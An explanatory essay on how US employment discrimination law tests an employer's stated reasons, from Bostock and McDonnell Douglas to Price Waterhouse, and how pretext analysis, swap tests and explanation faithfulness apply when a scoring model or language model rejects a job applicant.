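# How discrimination law treats stated motive, and what changes when the decision maker is a model

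## What discrimination law asks about reasons

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some other decision makers from treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, which lawyers call protected traits. A private employer in the United States can usually reject an applicant for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Many lawsuits therefore depend on why the employer acted. Courts have decades of practice in testing the explanations people give, but they developed that practice with human decision makers. Employers now also use software to screen applications, and language models, which are computer systems that produce text, can make a decision and write reasons for it.

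Suppose a woman with five years' experience, a safety certificate and a two-year gap in her employment applies to be a warehouse supervisor, and the company rejects her. A manager may have read her application and turned her down. A program may have scored all the applications, and the manager followed the score. Or a language model may have read her application, rejected her and, when she asked why, produced a courteous paragraph about her lack of leadership experience. She suspects that her sex influenced the decision. The legal question is the same in all three cases, but the evidence for answering it is very different.

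### The words "because of"

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964) is the main US statute on employment discrimination. Its central provision makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire people, fire them or otherwise discriminate against them "because of" their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the statute and publishes the amended text cited here.

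The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) depended on the meaning of "because of". Three employers had each fired a long-serving employee, allegedly for being gay or transgender. They did not dispute this reason for purposes of the appeal, so the Court had to decide only whether firing someone for that reason was firing them because of sex. The majority held that it was. It read "because of" to mean but-for cause, a factor without which the decision would have been different. To apply this test, it said, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several such causes. If two cars collide after one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both drivers caused the crash. Likewise, an employer who fires every woman he discovers to be a Yankees fan, but keeps male fans, fires those women because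 of sex, even though their being fans was also a cause.

The employers replied that if a friend asked the plaintiffs why they had lost their jobs, they would say it was for being gay or transgender, and would not mention sex. The majority agreed that people talk this way, because speakers pick the cause that will most interest the listener, and listing every but-for cause "would be tiring at best". But the legal test also counts the causes that speakers leave out. Two dissenting opinions rejected this approach as too literal. On the majority's reasoning, a decision maker's stated reason can be sincere and sensible and still omit the cause that makes the decision unlawful.

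Since 1991, a Title VII plaintiff can also win by showing that the trait was a motivating factor, meaning it played a part in the decision, even if the result would have been the same without it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, which lawyers usually call intentional discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the distinction in a footnote in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company that gave almost all its long-distance driving jobs to white drivers. The Court wrote that proof of discriminatory motive is "critical" to a disparate treatment claim, though judges can sometimes infer motive from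 different treatment alone. The same facts may support both kinds of claim.

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) is the founding impact case. As the U.S. Supreme Court summarized it in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), *Griggs* bars tests that in effect exclude minority applicants unless the employer shows that the tests are substantially related to job performance. Congress later wrote a version of this rule into Title VII. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. A plaintiff can also win by identifying a suitable alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision-making process for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter a good deal for opaque software. The Supreme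 Court also allowed impact claims against promotion systems that rest on managers' discretion, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988).

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact theory. In September 2025, the EEOC ordered an end to its investigations of impact charges and told staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact, the National Law Review reports. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion also requires every impact plaintiff to identify an equally effective alternative, although the text of Title VII makes that only one of two ways to win. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out that the opinion neither changes the statute nor ends private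 lawsuits. The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and its proposal has gone to the White House for review. An applicant who wants the agency's help now has a stronger incentive to plead disparate treatment, which requires proving why the employer acted.

### Motive, intent and cause

Motive is why someone acted, intent is what they meant to do, and cause is what made the difference to the outcome. In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished motive from intent with the example of a man who burns down his neighbor's house to improve the view. His motive is a better view, but he commits arson because he meant to burn the house. Suppose the manager rejects the warehouse applicant because he thinks the crew will work harder under a man. His motive is a productive warehouse, his intent is to reject a woman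 because she is a woman, and her sex is a cause if he would have hired a man with the same file.

An employer can break the law even with a respectable motive. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more than men for their pensions because women on average live longer. The employer bore women no ill will and its statistics appeared accurate, but it still lost, because any individual woman might die as early as a man and would have paid less if she were a man. An employer can also break the law without knowing which applicants have the protected trait. The *Bostock* majority gave the example of an employer that rejects everyone who ticks a single box on an application form for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. This closely resembles software from which a developer has removed the applicant's sex, except that the employer chose a rule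 based on race or religion, whereas a program may have learned such a rule from data without anyone choosing it.

Courts often conflate these ideas. *Teamsters* calls for proof of "motive" where other opinions use "intent", and *Bostock* itself refers to an employer's further "intentions (or motivations)" as if the words were interchangeable. This does little harm when one manager holds the motive, forms the intent and makes the decision, but it does more when a score determines the outcome, because the applicant's sex may then have changed the result even though nobody wanted or intended it to.

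### How courts infer the real reason

Occasionally an employer states an unlawful reason openly. Feliberto Trujillo, a witness in *Teamsters*, worked on the company's loading dock in Denver and applied to become a long-distance driver in 1967. A personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano, and that as far as the officer knew, the company had no Chicano drivers. The government presented more than 40 such incidents, along with company-wide figures showing that in 1971 Black employees made up 5% of the workforce but 0.4% of long-distance drivers (8 out of 1,828). The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this evidence proved a practice of intentional discrimination.

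Most plaintiffs have no witness like the Denver personnel officer. Louis Aikens, a Black employee of the Washington, D.C., post office, was passed over for promotion for years in favor of white colleagues. He had a master's degree, while only two of the 12 white employees promoted ahead of him had any education beyond high school. The Postal Service's witnesses said he was not promoted because he had declined several lateral transfers that would have broadened his experience. The trial judge ruled for the Postal Service after wrongly requiring direct evidence of discriminatory intent. In *United States Postal Service Board of Governors v. Aikens* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back. It said that there will seldom be "eyewitness" testimony to an employer's mental processes, so a plaintiff may rely on circumstantial evidence, and the trial court must decide whose explanation it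 believes. The Court quoted an English judge who said in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", even though it is hard to prove.

A stated reason helps because the court can check it. If Aikens really lost his promotion because he declined transfers, white employees who declined them should have been held back too. A Stanford AI Lab guide for machine-learning researchers gives a similar example from federal enforcement materials. A company dismisses a Black employee charged with theft, under a rule that appears to require it. The investigator asks how the company treated white employees charged with the same offense. If it only suspended them, the rule does not explain the dismissal. An employer also raises suspicion by giving different justifications at different times. Such evidence can show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning that it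 hides the real one. Courts usually organize the inquiry around a test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

### The stages of a lawsuit

How much of this evidence a plaintiff can get depends on how far her case has gone. Under Title VII she normally begins by filing a charge with the EEOC, and can sue once the agency notifies her that she may. Her complaint then alleges what happened and which law the employer broke. The employer may respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the facts in the complaint, even if true, do not make out a plausible legal claim. Gerald Bostock's case failed at this stage in the lower courts because the federal appeals court for his region held that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation.

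If the complaint survives, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and let the other side's lawyers examine its witnesses under oath. The applicant may now see the manager's emails and the successful candidate's file, and if software played a part, she can ask for its scores, settings and logs. The employer also has to commit to an account of its reasons. After discovery, the employer often moves for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can grant when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. If the judge refuses and the parties do not settle, a jury or a judge hears the witnesses and decides what the real reason was.

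This sequence is hard on someone rejected by software, because she has to describe a plausible case of discrimination in her complaint before she has any right to see how the software works.

### How models reach a result

A scoring model is a formula whose numbers come from data. Suppose the warehouse company trains one on records of its past hires, and the resulting formula gives 10 points for each year of experience and 20 for a safety certificate, and deducts 15 for each year out of work. The applicant gets 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. If the pass mark is 50, she fails. Without the deduction she would have scored 70, so the employment gap made the difference. Commercial models may combine thousands of facts in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, but an investigator with access can still change an input and run the calculation again.

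The formula does not show why a gap lowers an applicant's chances so much. Perhaps people with gaps did worse in the job, or perhaps earlier managers marked down women returning from childcare and the training process reproduced their habit. In the second case, the gap would be a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that stands in for a protected trait. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates why models learn such patterns with an extreme example, in which a bank wants to predict its customers' incomes and knows only their sex. Because men earn more on average, the model makes smaller errors if it predicts a higher income for every man. Withholding the trait does not solve the problem, since a model can often infer it from other facts. But *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often understand the disparate treatment rule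 for algorithms to mean only that the trait should not be a direct input. The warehouse formula satisfies the rule when it is understood that way.

A language model also calculates with numbers learned from data, but it works on text. It breaks the text into short pieces, computes how probable each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the company has instructed the model to answer "interview" or "reject", the word it produces is the decision. Zollo and colleagues argue that existing discrimination law applies directly when a model screens résumés in this way. The law applies less directly when the model only summarizes a résumé or chats with a recruiter, because its output is then not itself a decision about who gets what.

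When the applicant asks for an explanation, the model runs the same process again on a longer text, which now includes her application, the rejection and her question, and produces words that plausibly follow. It does not look up a stored reason. The result is a generated reason, a stated reason written by a language model when someone asks for one. Traces of the earlier calculation may influence the new text, but nothing in the process ensures that the text describes them, and a second request may well produce a different reason. Managers also misremember and lie, but a manager was present when he made the decision, and a lawyer can question him about it under oath.

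Many language models write out a chain of thought, reasoning that they produce before the answer. This is arguably better evidence than a reason requested afterwards, because the model's answer builds on the text that precedes it, but it can still leave out something that mattered. Researchers therefore ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that changed the output. "Lack of leadership experience" may be true of a female applicant and still be an unfaithful explanation if the model accepts men with no more of it. Researchers have measured how often this happens in hiring.

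The usual way to find out whether a protected trait affected a model's decision is a swap test, which runs the same case twice, changing only the trait or a signal of it, such as a first name, and compares the results. This closely follows the *Bostock* instruction to change one thing at a time. The same test can't be run on a manager who has already read the file. Because many language models choose their words partly at random, a tester should run each version many times. The method also works on systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. The Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment by Datta and colleagues, who created 1,000 fresh web browsers and set half to male and half to female in Google's ad settings. After all the browsers had visited the same job sites, those set to male received a career-change advertisement 1,816 times and those set to female received it 311 times.

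Such a result is strong evidence of cause, but it does not establish intent, and some scholars object to it even as a test of cause. Some doubt that it makes sense to speak of the same person with a different race or sex. Others note that a trait people have from birth shapes their schooling and careers, so holding the rest of the file constant hides part of the trait's effect. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." would not change the warehouse formula's result, because the two-year gap would still be there. Zollo and colleagues warn that a model's measured bias can shift when users alter its settings or hold a longer conversation with it, so a model could pass a swap test in the laboratory and still discriminate when an employer uses it.

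## McDonnell Douglas v. Green: testing a stated reason for pretext

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and laboratory technician, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. Green, a longtime civil rights activist, protested that his discharge and the company's hiring practices were racially motivated. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Courts still use the procedure from that case to test an employer's stated reason when a plaintiff has no direct evidence of discrimination.

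As part of the protest, Green and other activists held a "stall-in". Five teams of four cars were to block the main roads to the plant during the morning rush, and the drivers were to stay in their locked cars until the police came. Green stopped his car on one of the roads at about 7 a.m. and refused to move it. The police towed the car and arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In July 1965, during a picket that Green led, someone chained and padlocked the front door of a downtown building with company employees inside. Green apparently knew of this "lock-in" beforehand, but the judges disagreed about how involved he was.

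Three weeks later the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down, citing the stall-in and the lock-in. He complained to the EEOC that the real reasons were his race and his civil rights work. The agency found reasonable cause to believe that the company had punished him for his activism, but it made no finding about race, so the trial judge dismissed the race claim. The judge also ruled that the company had rejected Green solely for taking part in illegal demonstrations.

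The Supreme Court unanimously sent the race claim back for trial because an applicant can sue whether or not the EEOC has found cause. The Court said an employer may refuse to rehire someone who blocked the roads to its plant, but only if it applies the same standard to people of every race. Green could therefore look for evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious to it. Other relevant evidence included the company's treatment of Green while he worked there, its reaction to his lawful protests, and its general record on minority employment. The Court cautioned that statistics might not settle why one particular applicant was rejected. Green lost the retrial, and an appeals court affirmed in 1976.

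### Three steps and two kinds of burden

The plaintiff must first make a prima facie case, a showing that obliges the other side to answer. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. He met this test easily because the company conceded that his past work had been satisfactory. The Court added that the details of the test would vary with the facts. Courts now apply versions of it to claims about age, disability, housing and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

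These facts create a presumption of discrimination, although they are consistent with many innocent explanations. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) that people seldom act without any reason, especially in business, so an employer that rejects a qualified applicant and cannot offer a lawful reason more likely than not had an unlawful one.

The employer must then state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a state agency had fired Joyce Burdine and kept a man in her division, and its director testified that she and two colleagues did not work well together. The appeals court required the agency to prove that this was its true reason. The Supreme Court held that the employer has only a burden of production, which means it must offer admissible evidence of a lawful reason but need not prove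 that the reason is true. The reason must still be clear and reasonably specific so that the plaintiff has a fair chance to attack it.

Once the employer has done this, the presumption disappears, and the plaintiff has to show that the stated reason is a pretext. She has the burden of persuasion throughout the case, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### What a false reason proves

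Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, was fired after a series of disciplinary charges. His employer said that he had broken the rules too often and too seriously, but the trial judge did not believe this. The judge found that Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' violations, that colleagues had gone unpunished for worse conduct, and that his boss had manufactured the final confrontation. The judge still ruled against Hicks, because the boss might have acted out of personal dislike rather than racial bias. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law allowed this ruling. A judge or jury that disbelieves the employer may find discrimination, but does not have to. The four dissenters objected that plaintiffs would now have to disprove reasons that the employer had never given.

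Some lower courts read *Hicks* to mean that a plaintiff always needs evidence of discrimination beyond proof that the stated reason is false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Roger Reeves, 57, was fired by his employer of 40 years, which said he had kept inaccurate attendance records. He offered evidence that his records were accurate, and that one of the managers behind his dismissal had said he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. A jury found for him, and the Court reinstated the verdict. It held that a prima facie case, together with enough evidence that the employer's reason is false, can support a verdict of discrimination.

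The Court gave two grounds for this. Juries in any kind of case may treat a party's lie about an important fact as evidence of guilt. And the employer knows better than anyone why it acted, so if its stated reason turns out to be false, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left. An employer should still win if the record conclusively shows another lawful reason, or if the plaintiff has cast only weak doubt on the stated reason and there is abundant independent evidence that nobody discriminated. An honest mistake does not support the same inference as a lie, and many courts protect an employer that sincerely believed its stated reason, even if that reason was wrong.

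### Evidence that exposes a pretext

Changes in an employer's explanation are among the most useful evidence a plaintiff can find in discovery. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck & Co.* (2001), Sears had given different justifications at different times for not hiring Francisco Santana, a Hispanic applicant. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that this was in itself evidence of pretext. Someone who remembers the real reason should not need to replace it. Added detail is weaker evidence than a contradiction, since an employer may have had several reasons and mentioned only one at first.

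Green was entitled to look for employees who had been treated better than he was, whom lawyers call comparators. For example, in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a trucking company accused two white workers and a Black worker of stealing antifreeze from a customer's shipment, but fired only the white workers. The Supreme Court allowed them to sue and did not require the three men's conduct to match in every detail. Lower courts have often been stricter about who counts as comparable. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports a recent case in which a dismissed teacher lost because he had not shown that his school treated teachers of other races better.

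An employer's departure from its own procedures can also suggest pretext. Nielsen Media Research fired an older recruiter for breaking company rules. It did not first put her on a formal improvement plan, which she said was its normal practice. In *Earl v. Nielsen Media Research* (2011), a case under California's age discrimination law, the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could infer pretext from such a departure if it worked to her disadvantage.

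An employer that gives too vague a reason can lose before the plaintiff has to prove pretext. The State Department repeatedly declined to promote Figueroa, a Hispanic Foreign Service officer. It described its selection boards' criteria and said, in effect, that other candidates had ranked higher. The D.C. Circuit held in *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019) that this did not satisfy the employer's burden of production, because the department had not explained how the boards applied the criteria to Figueroa himself, which left him unable to rebut their judgment.

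### When a model made the decision

The warehouse applicant from the previous section can make a prima facie case in much the same way whether a manager or a model rejected her. She has relevant experience and a safety certificate, the company turned her down, and it kept looking or hired a man. The company might reply that she was not qualified because she scored 40 and the pass mark was 50. The Sixth Circuit rejected a similar argument about a human decision in *Wexler v. White's Fine Furniture* (2003). It held that a court may not use the employer's disputed reason to decide whether the plaintiff was qualified, because that would deny the plaintiff the chance to challenge it.

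The company must next produce a reason, and "the software ranked her low" is probably not specific enough, at least for a court that follows *Figueroa*. The State Department's boards had also ranked the candidates, and the D.C. Circuit required an explanation of why Figueroa ranked where he did. An example in *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), an Eleventh Circuit case that did not involve artificial intelligence, supports the same view. An interviewer who says only that he disliked an applicant's appearance may not have given a specific enough reason, but he has if he adds that the applicant had uncombed hair and dandruff on his shoulders. For the simple warehouse formula, the equivalent is that a 30-point deduction for two years out of work took the applicant below the pass mark. Unlike a bare rank from a model that nobody can interpret, this reason gives her a claim she can test. She can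 check it against the scores of men with similar gaps, and she can argue that the gap is a proxy for sex.

The company may answer that following the ranking really was its reason. That could be true of the manager who followed it, and a court with a less demanding view of the employer's burden might accept it. But the answer doesn't explain why the model ranked her low. If it were always enough, a company could meet its burden by buying software it did not understand.

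A reason generated by a model can be specific, such as "lack of leadership experience", and still be doubtful evidence of why the model rejected an applicant. Nobody at the company can testify from personal knowledge that leadership experience made the difference, as a manager could about his own decision. The company could get better evidence by running her application many times with and without an added leadership role. If the model rejects both versions equally often, the missing experience probably did not cause the rejection.

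Suppose the applicant asks twice for the reason, and the model first cites her lack of leadership experience and then her employment gap. These are literally shifting explanations. With a human employer, the inference of pretext rests largely on the idea that someone is making up a story to hide the truth. But a language model can give two different answers when nobody at the company is hiding anything. The discrepancy is good evidence that at least one answer is unreliable, and perhaps that neither describes the decision, but it is weak evidence that anyone is hiding the truth.

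The position changes once people at the company adopt the reasons. If a human resources officer tells the EEOC that the problem was leadership, and the company's lawyer later tells a court that it was the gap, the company has changed its story. It should not escape the usual inference of pretext because a model drafted both versions. The company would have a better answer if it had said from the start that a model generated the text and nobody had checked it. Failing to check the reasons is not discrimination, though a judge might still count it against the company.

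The other ground for the inference in *Reeves* is also weaker for models. When an employer's stated reason proves false, discrimination may be the best remaining explanation, because the employer knew its real reason and would have given a lawful one if it could. A company that uses an opaque model may not know why the model rejected someone. The assumption in *Furnco* that people in business rarely act arbitrarily does not carry over to a system that may react to a résumé's layout, or reject an application on one run and accept it on the next. *Hicks* allowed a judge to find that personal dislike explained the decision, though the employer had never mentioned it. An employer using a model could likewise suggest that some harmless quirk caused the result, and the plaintiff would struggle to rule that out by argument alone.

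She may be able to rule it out by experiment. Human comparators always differ from the plaintiff in some respect, and the two sides argue about whether the difference matters. If the company has kept the model, she can get closer comparisons from a swap test and similar reruns:

| Comparator | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Her own file with "Ms." changed to "Mr." and a man's first name | Whether that signal of sex changed the outcome |
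| Real applications from men with a two-year employment gap | Whether the model treats the gap alike for men and women |
| Real applications from men with no leadership experience | Whether the generated reason applies to men as well |
| Her own file without the gap | Whether the gap changed the outcome, which helps to show whether it acted as a proxy |

These comparisons should be run on the version of the system that made the decision. Companies update models often, so a test run a year later may use a different version. It is also unclear whether an American court would formally accept an invented applicant as a comparator, since the case law is mostly about real employees. If not, an expert witness could still present the results as evidence of what caused the different outcomes. Using the men's real applications avoids this objection, and she can ask for them in discovery.

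Software that applies the same procedure to every file leaves fewer irregularities for a plaintiff to find, but the people who use it still create them. If the manager interviewed two men who scored 45 but turned the applicant away because she scored below 50, he departed from the company's own rule. The logs might be a more reliable record of this than his memory. A company also creates an irregularity if it changes the pass mark or rewrites the model's instructions halfway through a round of hiring.

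### The dispute over the test

The Supreme Court designed the three steps for trials in which a judge had heard all the evidence. Courts now use them mainly at summary judgment, and two justices want the Court to reconsider that use. In March 2025, the Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, brought by a Christian fire chief who was fired after attending a church-sponsored leadership event during working hours. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. He complained that the Court had made the test up "out of whole cloth" and that the test produces "troubling outcomes on the ground", as quoted by the law-firm blog Employment Law Worldview.

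The two justices returned to the subject that June in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then the job she already had to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished that extra requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. It assumed that the three-step test applied and did not reconsider it. Thomas wrote separately that the test has no basis in the statute and fits badly with cases in which the employer had both lawful and unlawful motives. The Congressional Research Service notes that he also said the Court had never required lower courts to use the test at summary judgment.

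Critics say that a separate inquiry into pretext demands more of plaintiffs than the ordinary rule for summary judgment, since good evidence of discrimination may have little to do with whether the stated reason is false. The legal scholar Sandra Sperino also objects to the employer's lighter burden, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025) that courts give legal effect to reasons that employers have not fully proved.

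The case for keeping the test is mostly practical. Michael Steinberg, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, told Bloomberg Government that getting rid of it would make the law less predictable, because courts like tests with definite elements. It would also unsettle decades of precedent under other statutes. The test forces the employer to commit to a reason, which helps plaintiffs who have little other evidence. Critics object that judges invented the test. The civil rights lawyer Paul Mollica replies in Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025) that Congress never defined "discriminate" and left judges to interpret Title VII, so the whole field is judge-made "by design". His reply answers the objection about legitimacy better than the one about summary judgment, which a written rule already governs.

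Several appeals courts already allow alternatives. Since 2011, a plaintiff in the Eleventh Circuit has been able to reach trial with a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence, such as suspicious timing, ambiguous remarks and better treatment of others. In December 2025 the court applied this approach in *Ismael v. Roundtree*, the case of a deputy sheriff who said that his department fired him for complaining of racial harassment. The trial judge had considered only whether the department's reason was false and a cover for retaliation, and the appeals court told him to consider all the evidence. The Seventh Circuit has dropped the "mosaic" label but also considers the evidence as a whole. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, applies a strict standard known as "pretext-plus". According to Bloomberg Government, plaintiffs there must prove both that the stated reason is false and that discrimination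 was the real one. If that means they need independent evidence of discrimination in every case, the standard is hard to reconcile with *Reeves*, which overturned a Fifth Circuit decision for requiring such evidence.

By October 2025, the Fourth and Tenth Circuits had cited Thomas's opinions in relaxing the pretext requirement, and both plaintiffs could go to trial. One of them, a Morgan State University professor, said the university paid her less than her male colleagues. Among the lower courts, one federal judge in Tennessee adopted Thomas's approach, while others in Tennessee and Oklahoma left the question to the appeals courts.

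The Supreme Court has so far shown no wish to settle the matter. On January 12, 2026, it refused without comment to hear the case of Julio Licinio, whom a New York state university removed as dean of medicine. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented him, says the university removed him a month after he complained about a pay cut for his wife, a professor of Asian ancestry, and that a university official admitted his complaints "could have been part of" the reason. In May the Court turned down a case from two former steelworkers in Arkansas and another about the test's "continued viability", which is reported in Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). In October it refused to hear a Black career counselor's suit, described in Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. In November it declined a white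 former news anchor's request to review the Fifth Circuit's standard. The Court usually holds back similar petitions when it has agreed to decide an issue, so these refusals suggest that it has not taken up the question.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2* explains that *Shelton v. Cuyahoga Metropolitan Housing Authority*, one of the petitions scheduled for the justices' conference in late September, raised the narrower question of whether a plaintiff must disprove the employer's stated reason at all. The question matters for software because the stated reason may be a score. If the warehouse company says it rejected the applicant for her low score, she cannot disprove that, because her score was low. A court that requires her to prove the reason false could rule against her even if a swap test showed that her sex had lowered the score. A court that considers all the evidence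 would let a jury see the test. The 1973 opinion leaves room for the second approach, since Green could win by showing that McDonnell Douglas's reason was either a pretext or "discriminatory in its application".

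## Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins: decisions with lawful and unlawful reasons

The three-step pretext test suits a dispute over which of two reasons was the real one, but an employer can act on a sincere, lawful reason and an unlawful one at the same time. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court decided who wins when both played a part, and Congress changed that rule two years later.

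Ann Hopkins was a senior manager in the Washington, D.C., office of Price Waterhouse, a national accounting firm. The partners in her office proposed her for partnership in 1982. The firm had 662 partners, seven of them women, and she was the only woman among that year's 88 candidates. She had played a key role in winning a $25 million contract with the State Department, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of securing major contracts. Her clients praised her. But both supporters and opponents of her candidacy said she was sometimes too aggressive, and that she was harsh and impatient with her staff.

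The firm invited all its partners to comment in writing on the candidates, and 32 commented on Hopkins. Thirteen supported her, eight opposed her, three recommended waiting, and eight said they did not know enough to judge. One partner called her "macho", another suggested that she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third advised "a course at charm school". The Policy Board put her candidacy on hold for a year. Thomas Beyer, the partner responsible for explaining the decision to her, told her to walk, talk and "dress more femininely", to wear make-up and jewelry, and to have her hair styled. When her office declined to propose her again, she resigned and sued.

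The trial judge found that the firm had not invented its complaints about Hopkins's interpersonal skills. It had promoted some men with similar failings, but those men had strengths that she lacked, so she had not proved pretext. He also found that some of the partners' comments about her came from stereotypes about how women should behave, and that the firm had given those comments weight. He could not say whether she would have become a partner without them.

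He relied partly on Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, who testified that stereotyping had probably influenced even some comments that did not mention sex. For example, one partner who had little contact with Hopkins wrote that her staff "universally disliked" her. Fiske admitted she could not be certain that stereotyping had influenced any particular comment. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, objected that she had never met the people involved or checked whether their criticisms were accurate. Four other justices replied that nobody needs training in psychology to recognize a stereotype in the advice about charm school.

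### The same-decision defense

Four justices joined a plurality opinion, the leading opinion when none has a majority. They held that once a plaintiff proves that her sex played "a motivating part" in a decision, the employer is liable unless it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. Lawyers call this the same-decision defense. Two more justices agreed that the burden should move to the employer in Hopkins's case. The lower courts had required clear and convincing proof of the defense, but the Supreme Court required only proof that it was more likely than not to be true, and sent the case back. In 1990 the trial judge found that the firm had failed to meet even this lower standard and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

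To establish the defense, an employer must show that its lawful reason alone would have led it to make the same decision. It cannot rely on a reason that would have justified the decision but did not motivate it at the time. If the warehouse company's model ignored safety certificates, for example, the company could not defend a rejection by pointing out that the applicant had no certificate.

The justices disagreed about what "because of" means. The plurality said it does not mean but-for cause. If two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone, neither is a but-for cause of the movement, because the object would have moved without it. The plurality thought it absurd to conclude that neither force caused the movement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed only with the result, replied that Congress did mean but-for cause, because it wanted to stop discriminatory acts and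 not "mere discriminatory thoughts". She still favored shifting the burden of proof to the employer where a plaintiff has direct evidence that the employer gave substantial weight to a forbidden trait, since a plaintiff often cannot prove what would have happened otherwise.

Kennedy would have left the burden of proof on Hopkins. He also found a weakness in the example of the two forces, since the plurality's own defense would excuse an employer with two reasons that were each sufficient alone. That employer would have made the same decision without the unlawful reason.

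### A truthful answer at the moment of decision

The plurality said that sex plays a "motivating part" in a decision if the employer, asked for its reasons "at the moment of the decision", would have mentioned the applicant's sex in "a truthful response". Nobody actually asks the employer this question, but it defines what the plaintiff has to prove with evidence such as the partners' comments. Kennedy called the test "hypothetical and retrospective". The plurality answered that its test is about all the reasons an employer had, whereas under a but-for test a court removes one reason and guesses what would have happened without it.

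The test assumes an employer that has reasons when it decides, knows what they are, and can report them honestly or lie about them. That assumption did not fully fit even in Hopkins's case. A partner might sincerely have thought her abrasive without noticing that he tolerated the same behavior in men, and his honest answer would not have mentioned her sex. The plurality partly addressed this problem by saying that an employer who acts on the belief that women cannot or must not be aggressive has acted on the basis of gender. On that view, the partner does not have to recognize his belief as bias.

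A scoring model cannot answer a question about its reasons, because it produces only a number. A language model can, and the company could ask it immediately after the decision, but the reason it gave would still be generated. That reason might be correct only by luck, and if it were false, it would not be a lie. A chain of thought is at least produced at the time of the decision, though it may be incomplete.

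A model therefore cannot meet the test as literally worded. A court could preserve the test's purpose by asking for a faithful explanation instead of a truthful one. That would mean finding out what affected the model's output, and a swap test, which changes one factor, can help. The plurality distinguished that method from its own, but with a scoring model it can also reveal a factor that lowered the score without changing the decision, which is close to what the plurality meant by playing a part. A difficulty remains because the plurality would put its question to the employer, and a manager who followed the score could truthfully give the score as his reason.

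### What Congress changed in 1991

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added two provisions to Title VII. Under the first, the motivating-factor rule, an employer breaks the law if race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". The second changed the same-decision defense. Under the 1989 decision, an employer could defeat the claim by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. Now that proof only limits what the plaintiff can recover. A court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change some practices, and make it pay the plaintiff's legal fees and costs for that claim, but the court cannot award damages or back pay, or order the employer to hire or promote the plaintiff.

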